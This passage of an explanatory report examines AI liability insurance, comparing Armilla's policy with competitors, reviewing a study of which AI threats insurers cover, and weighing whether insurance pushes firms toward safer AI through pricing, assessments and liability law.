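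W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". The Stack points out that the definition of AI seems to include older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots. A company could lose cover for a claim because a supplier used a fraud filter, although a court might not read the exclusion so literally.

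Insurers have seldom used the exclusions they file, so the spread of these exclusions is easy to overstate. Armilla has become more measured on this point. In January it promoted its higher limits with a headline about traditional insurers retreating from AI risk, but it later wrote in *Protecting AI Pioneers* that most of the exclusions insurers were exploring were "not in force yet".

Armilla also has competitors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with insurance for AI agents (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It advertises limits of up to $50 million, twice Armilla's, and ties cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo, another Lloyd's-backed MGA, began underwriting in January 2026 and targets mid-sized companies. Munich Re's long-running aiSure product backs performance guarantees, so it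 competes more directly with Armilla's warranty than its liability policy. Munich Re also launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

Harbor, which is newer still, says it checks each decision an AI agent makes against the customer's rules, blocks those that break them, and insures the remaining risk (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). It reassesses an agent whenever the agent's model, tools or data change, which could help catch failures after an update that a single test before the policy starts would miss.

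### Thirty threats out of 55

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of these products. It compares 55 threats, such as hallucination, model drift and data poisoning, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination as covered, excluded, unclear or not publicly addressed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

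They coded Armilla's liability policy as covering 30 of the 55 threats, compared with 44 for AIUC's, 22 for Testudo's and 12 for Munich Re's aiSure. They also found that one of W. R. Berkley's exclusions removed cover for 39 threats. They counted only three for Verisk's, because they followed the published wording closely, but warned that its practical reach could be wider.

These counts are based on insurers' public claims. Leung and colleagues count a policy as covering hallucination if its product page lists that risk, even if the contract's conditions would defeat most claims. They therefore treat their counts as an upper bound and expect that a study of the contracts themselves would find substantially less cover.

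The difference could be large for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The study codes Armilla's policy as covering it. But under Vanguard AI, Armilla's policy applies when no cyber event has occurred, and an insurer could well call prompt injection a cyber event. Leung and colleagues themselves expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for many such attacks.

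The counts are also a poor way to rank the products. Much of AIUC's lead over Armilla comes from ten closely related threats involving add-on "skills" for AI agents. Munich Re's count is low because its product has a narrower purpose, and a customer worried only about model drift might prefer it. The counts also don't reflect how often each threat causes harm. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, the researchers classed none as model drift, though seven products covered it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Drift may be more common than this suggests, because public incident reports usually describe the harm and may not identify a gradual decline in the model as its cause.

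Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers correlated losses across the many companies that depend on the same underlying model. If the model failed, one company's policy might still pay its own claim, but the total across all the companies would be harder to cover. If 40 Armilla customers each had $5 million of cover for the same language model, and a bad update led to a full claim from every one, the insurers would owe $200 million at about the same time.

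A company can reduce its own exposure by keeping a second model from another developer ready for use. For the insurance market, Leung and colleagues consider shared reinsurance pools, bonds that pass extreme losses to investors, and a government backstop. They think each would require more data on AI failures or a major loss before people set it up. They expect insurers to first add lower caps or exclusions for failures at a model developer. Armilla's customers would then bear more of the loss if a model they share with many other companies failed.

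## Does the insurance push firms toward better AI practice? The argument in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of AI insurance make two separate claims: that it gives companies the confidence to use AI, and that it makes the AI they use safer. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, made the first claim when the liability policy went on sale. He said the policy could encourage more companies to adopt AI, according to *AI Insurance Emerges as Chatbot Failures Highlight New Liabilities*, a summary of the Financial Times's report.

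Companies can adopt more AI without handling it any better, and total harm can grow even if they do handle it better. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents involving frontier AI doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, but the yearly number of incidents quadrupled. They warn that the data is noisy, and Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, a competitor of Armilla. If the trend is real, insurers can take little credit for it, because specialist AI liability cover barely existed in those years. To claim credit, Armilla would need to show that its customers' systems improved faster than similar systems elsewhere.

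Philip Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy, argues that insurance encourages safer AI. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, Dawson and Wahl (2026) write that insurers judge companies on evidence rather than intentions. Companies that can document their tests and controls get better terms, which gives them a financial reason to test and control their AI. Dawson and Wahl draw on a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group. By their account, the paper argues that insurance can serve as an alternative form of governance because firms must reduce their risks to get and keep cover.

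Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance business, said in the NBC News article *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* that insurers had driven the adoption of seat belts and could do the same for AI safety. The economist Gillian Hadfield, who does not sell insurance, made a narrower proposal in the same article. Governments would set acceptable levels of risk, private evaluators would check AI systems against them, and insurers could enforce them by making compliance a condition of cover.

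### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a firm less careful. Suppose a vendor's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, for an expected cost of $20,000. A filter that costs $8,000 a year would halve the chance and cut the expected cost by $10,000. An uninsured vendor would gain by buying the filter, but one with full cover at a fixed premium would spend the $8,000 and save nothing. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss.

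A $100,000 deductible helps a little, since the filter would then save the vendor $1,000 a year and the insurer the other $9,000. The insurer could cut $8,000 from the premium of any vendor that installed the filter, and both would be better off. It could also require the filter, or refuse to insure chatbots without one.

If the vendor has only $300,000 in assets and no insurance, bankruptcy caps its loss at $300,000. The filter is then worth only $3,000 a year to the vendor, so it doesn't buy one. An insurer that would have to pay the rest of the claim has more reason than the vendor to want the filter.

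Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, builds a general test from this kind of comparison. Insurance reduces harm on balance when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover creates. The scope to reduce harm is greatest where firms had poor incentives to begin with. Trout finds much less scope with small risks and accidents involving a firm's own products, because market pressure already gives the firm a reason to be careful.

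That is awkward for Armilla, because a hospital can stop paying for billing software that makes too many mistakes, with or without insurance. The argument is stronger for a lender whose model wrongly rejects loan applicants, since the applicants didn't choose the model and can't easily detect its errors.

### Refusals, discounts and conditions

Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times, in the article Armilla republished, that Chaucer would not cover AI systems it judged too prone to breakdown. "We will be selective, like any other insurance company," he said. He was describing Chaucer's intent at the launch, and his statement doesn't show whether it has refused any systems. The effect of a refusal would also depend on whether the firm fixed the system and reapplied, found a less demanding insurer, or used the system without cover.

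Selectivity also makes the results hard to interpret. If Armilla accepts only the best 60 of 100 applicants, its customers will have fewer failures than average even if none of them changes anything. The number of firms that failed an assessment, fixed the fault and passed would be better evidence of improvement. The warranty's entry test at least gives vendors a reason to fix faults.

There is little evidence on discounts. Dawson and Wahl say Armilla translates measured risk into coverage terms and prices, but Armilla has published no premium figures for the liability policy. The 2024 sample terms for the warranty set the premium at 3% to 5% of the subscription, a difference of $4,000 a year on a $200,000 contract. Even if that difference depended entirely on the model's quality, a vendor with 15 such contracts could save at most $60,000 a year by improving the model, which would pay for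 some extra testing but not much engineering.

Malpractice insurance for anesthesiologists is a much stronger example of discounts encouraging safer practice. Trout and colleagues recount that after premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the US anesthesiologists' society began pooling confidential claims to find out which practices were safer. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the insurance program was not the only cause.

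Armilla says it considers whether a customer's practices align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Trout and colleagues note that the standard requires reliability testing but sets no required scores and doesn't mention hallucinations. A company could meet it and still run a chatbot that is wrong 15% of the time. AIUC has an interest in this criticism because it publishes a competing standard with required scores, but the criticism is correct. Armilla would have to catch such a chatbot through its own tests.

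A condition also has to remain useful when the system changes. If a company passes its assessment in January and replaces the underlying model in March, the January result may then be of little use. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require regular retesting, and some standards already require it every quarter.

Armilla's performance trigger could even work against good monitoring. If a policy pays only when accuracy falls below an agreed level, a firm that lets its chatbot deteriorate could be covered for a mistake that it would have had to pay for itself if it had caught the decline early and restored the chatbot's accuracy. To avoid rewarding neglect, the policy would need to require the customer to monitor the system and fix faults promptly, and the insurer would have to enforce that.

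### Pricing without a history of claims

Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims. Ramakrishnan told Thaler, in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that Armilla can instead examine a model and project its probability of failure. He said the company had deployed hundreds of AI systems and tested many of them, and could use the data to estimate the losses from a failure. Munich Re also relies more on test results than on past losses, according to NBC News.

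The Washington think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that most insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Armilla can see a good deal of this when it tests a system, which gives it an advantage over an insurer that only sends out a form.

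But a failure rate alone doesn't determine the price of cover. The pricing formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and the customer's exposure. It then adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk of correlated losses, and adds a profit margin. Suppose a chatbot gives 500,000 answers a year and tests show that 2% of them, or 10,000, are wrong. If one in 10,000 of those wrong answers leads to a $100,000 claim, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. If one in 1,000 does, the expected cost is $1 million, even though the test result is the same.

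Armilla's litigation database is meant to help fill this gap. Armilla AI's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) counts 189 US cases and enforcement actions since 2012, and describes an analysis of 200 cases. About 5%, or roughly ten cases, concern hallucinations or misrepresentations. Armilla can learn from those cases who sues and on what grounds, but not how often a wrong answer leads to a lawsuit, because nobody has counted the wrong answers that led to nothing. Armilla acknowledges that court cases concern models companies deployed years earlier, and it uses technical tests to anticipate future risks.

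Even so, Armilla may be able to price differences between systems better than it can price the overall risk. If claims rise and fall in proportion to errors, a vendor that halves its chatbot's error rate also halves the expected cost of claims, whether that cost started at $100,000 or $1 million. Armilla could therefore offer a sensible discount even while guessing at the base price. The discount would be too large if the vendor fixed only harmless errors, such as misspelled street names, and left the ones that lead to lawsuits.

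### The cyber insurance precedent

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, think insurers will fail to push firms toward better AI practice because they failed to do the same for cybersecurity. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. As Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to firms that used them.

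Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity, and still have left it off for some old accounts. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

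Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better, partly because there is little agreement on which AI safeguards work. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that brokers and clients will press for light checks, and that an insurer that refuses may lose business to one that agrees.

Armilla has a good answer to part of this criticism, because it began as a testing company and has expertise that Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers lack. They also allow that narrow performance guarantees can work where companies have used AI for some time, and Armilla's warranty is close to that. Their objections apply more strongly to the liability policy, which covers a much wider range of harms, including libel and the decisions of AI agents. Armilla's expertise also doesn't protect it from competition, since a broker who finds the assessment too slow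 can take the client to a less demanding insurer.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could also learn about failures before they happen, because attacking a live AI system to find its weaknesses is fairly cheap. Insurers can also set a reasonable price without a record of past losses. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000.

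Trout also argues that crude premiums can do some good. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's AI use, the company has a reason to limit that use, even if the insurer can't tell how careful the company is. This is in tension with Ramakrishnan's hope that insurance will encourage adoption. Trout also effectively accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's point, since a premium based on scale gives a company no reason to make each system safer.

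Cyber insurance has improved, but it took a long time and its reach is limited. Even Trout and colleagues estimate that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses.

### Who pays for a lenient test

Armilla describes itself as both an assessor of AI risk and a managing general agent. It therefore has a reason to pass the systems it tests, because an applicant that fails does not buy a policy.

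An independent auditor has a similar conflict if the company it audits pays its fees. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. An insurer has a stronger reason to be accurate, because it pays the claims if it approves a bad risk. Weil would let an insurer hire an outside evaluator, as long as the evaluator answers to the insurer.

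Armilla likewise answers to insurers with money at stake, but it also gains from every sale. The insurers could reduce this conflict of interest by retesting a sample of the systems Armilla has passed, or by tying Armilla's pay to later claims. Harbor plans to put its own money behind the risk it insures, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

### Lawyers and fines

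A liability insurer can cut its costs by preventing harm or by making claims harder to win. Schwarcz and Wolff report that in cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because the record might help someone suing the customer. This saved the insurer money but kept the industry from learning what had gone wrong.

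Armilla, by contrast, tells companies to document their tests and oversight. It says more than half of the cases it analyzed involved allegations of poor validation or deceptive claims about performance. Good records can therefore help a company in court, even one that has improved very little. Trout thinks only public policy can fix this, through disclosure rules and clearer liability, which leave companies less to gain from hiding what happened.

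A related objection is that the policy covers some regulatory fines, and a fine may no longer deter a company if its insurer pays it. But the company may still face a higher premium or lose its cover, and it has to obey any order that comes with the fine. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with DoNotPay over its claims about AI, with a $193,000 penalty and strict limits on its conduct. Even if an insurer could reimburse a penalty like that, the company would still have to follow the limits.

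### Developers too large for the policy

Thaler reports that Armilla targets companies ranging from small businesses to the larger mid-market firms. Its $25 million limit could matter a great deal to them. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $25 million about every three and a quarter hours. A discount on a $25 million policy would not change how Anthropic trains a model.

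The largest developers want much more cover than insurers will sell them. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, 60 times Armilla's limit, and is reportedly paying part of it from its own funds. A large developer can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout thinks captives would do almost nothing to make AI safer, because they aren't independent enough to stand up to their owners.

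Armilla could still influence developers through their customers. If it charged more to insure products built on an unreliable model, vendors might switch models, and the developer would have a reason to improve. But Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying models, because three developers account for more than 80% of deployments. An insurer that followed this advice would avoid a potentially ruinous loss but have much less reason to care how reliable those models are.

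For the worst catastrophes, even a much larger policy would have little effect. An insurer with $5 billion in capital can lose no more than $5 billion, whether the damage is $50 billion or $16 trillion. Weil therefore expects premiums to reflect such extreme risks poorly. He would require frontier developers to insure against harms that private capital can pay for, and have all of them share the cost of some larger ones. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, which could set safety rules for its members. Armilla's policy follows neither proposal.

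### The need for liability law

Liability insurance gives firms a reason to be careful only if someone can make them pay for harm. If the law doesn't let a rejected job applicant sue the company that made the screening software, that company has no claim to insure against and no premium to reduce. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's AI policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability.

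Courts are still deciding who is liable when AI causes harm. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court has let a hiring discrimination case proceed against the software vendor, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used its product. If that theory succeeds, vendors will have more reason to buy cover like Armilla's and to test their products for bias. A drawback of wider liability is that compensating people through insurance is expensive, as The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* points out.

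Schwarcz and Wolff prefer direct regulation, while Trout wants policy that helps insurance work. All three agree that governments should require more disclosure from AI companies, and they welcome California's 2025 transparency law for large developers. Mandatory incident reports would be especially useful to Armilla, which could compare its test results with later failures.
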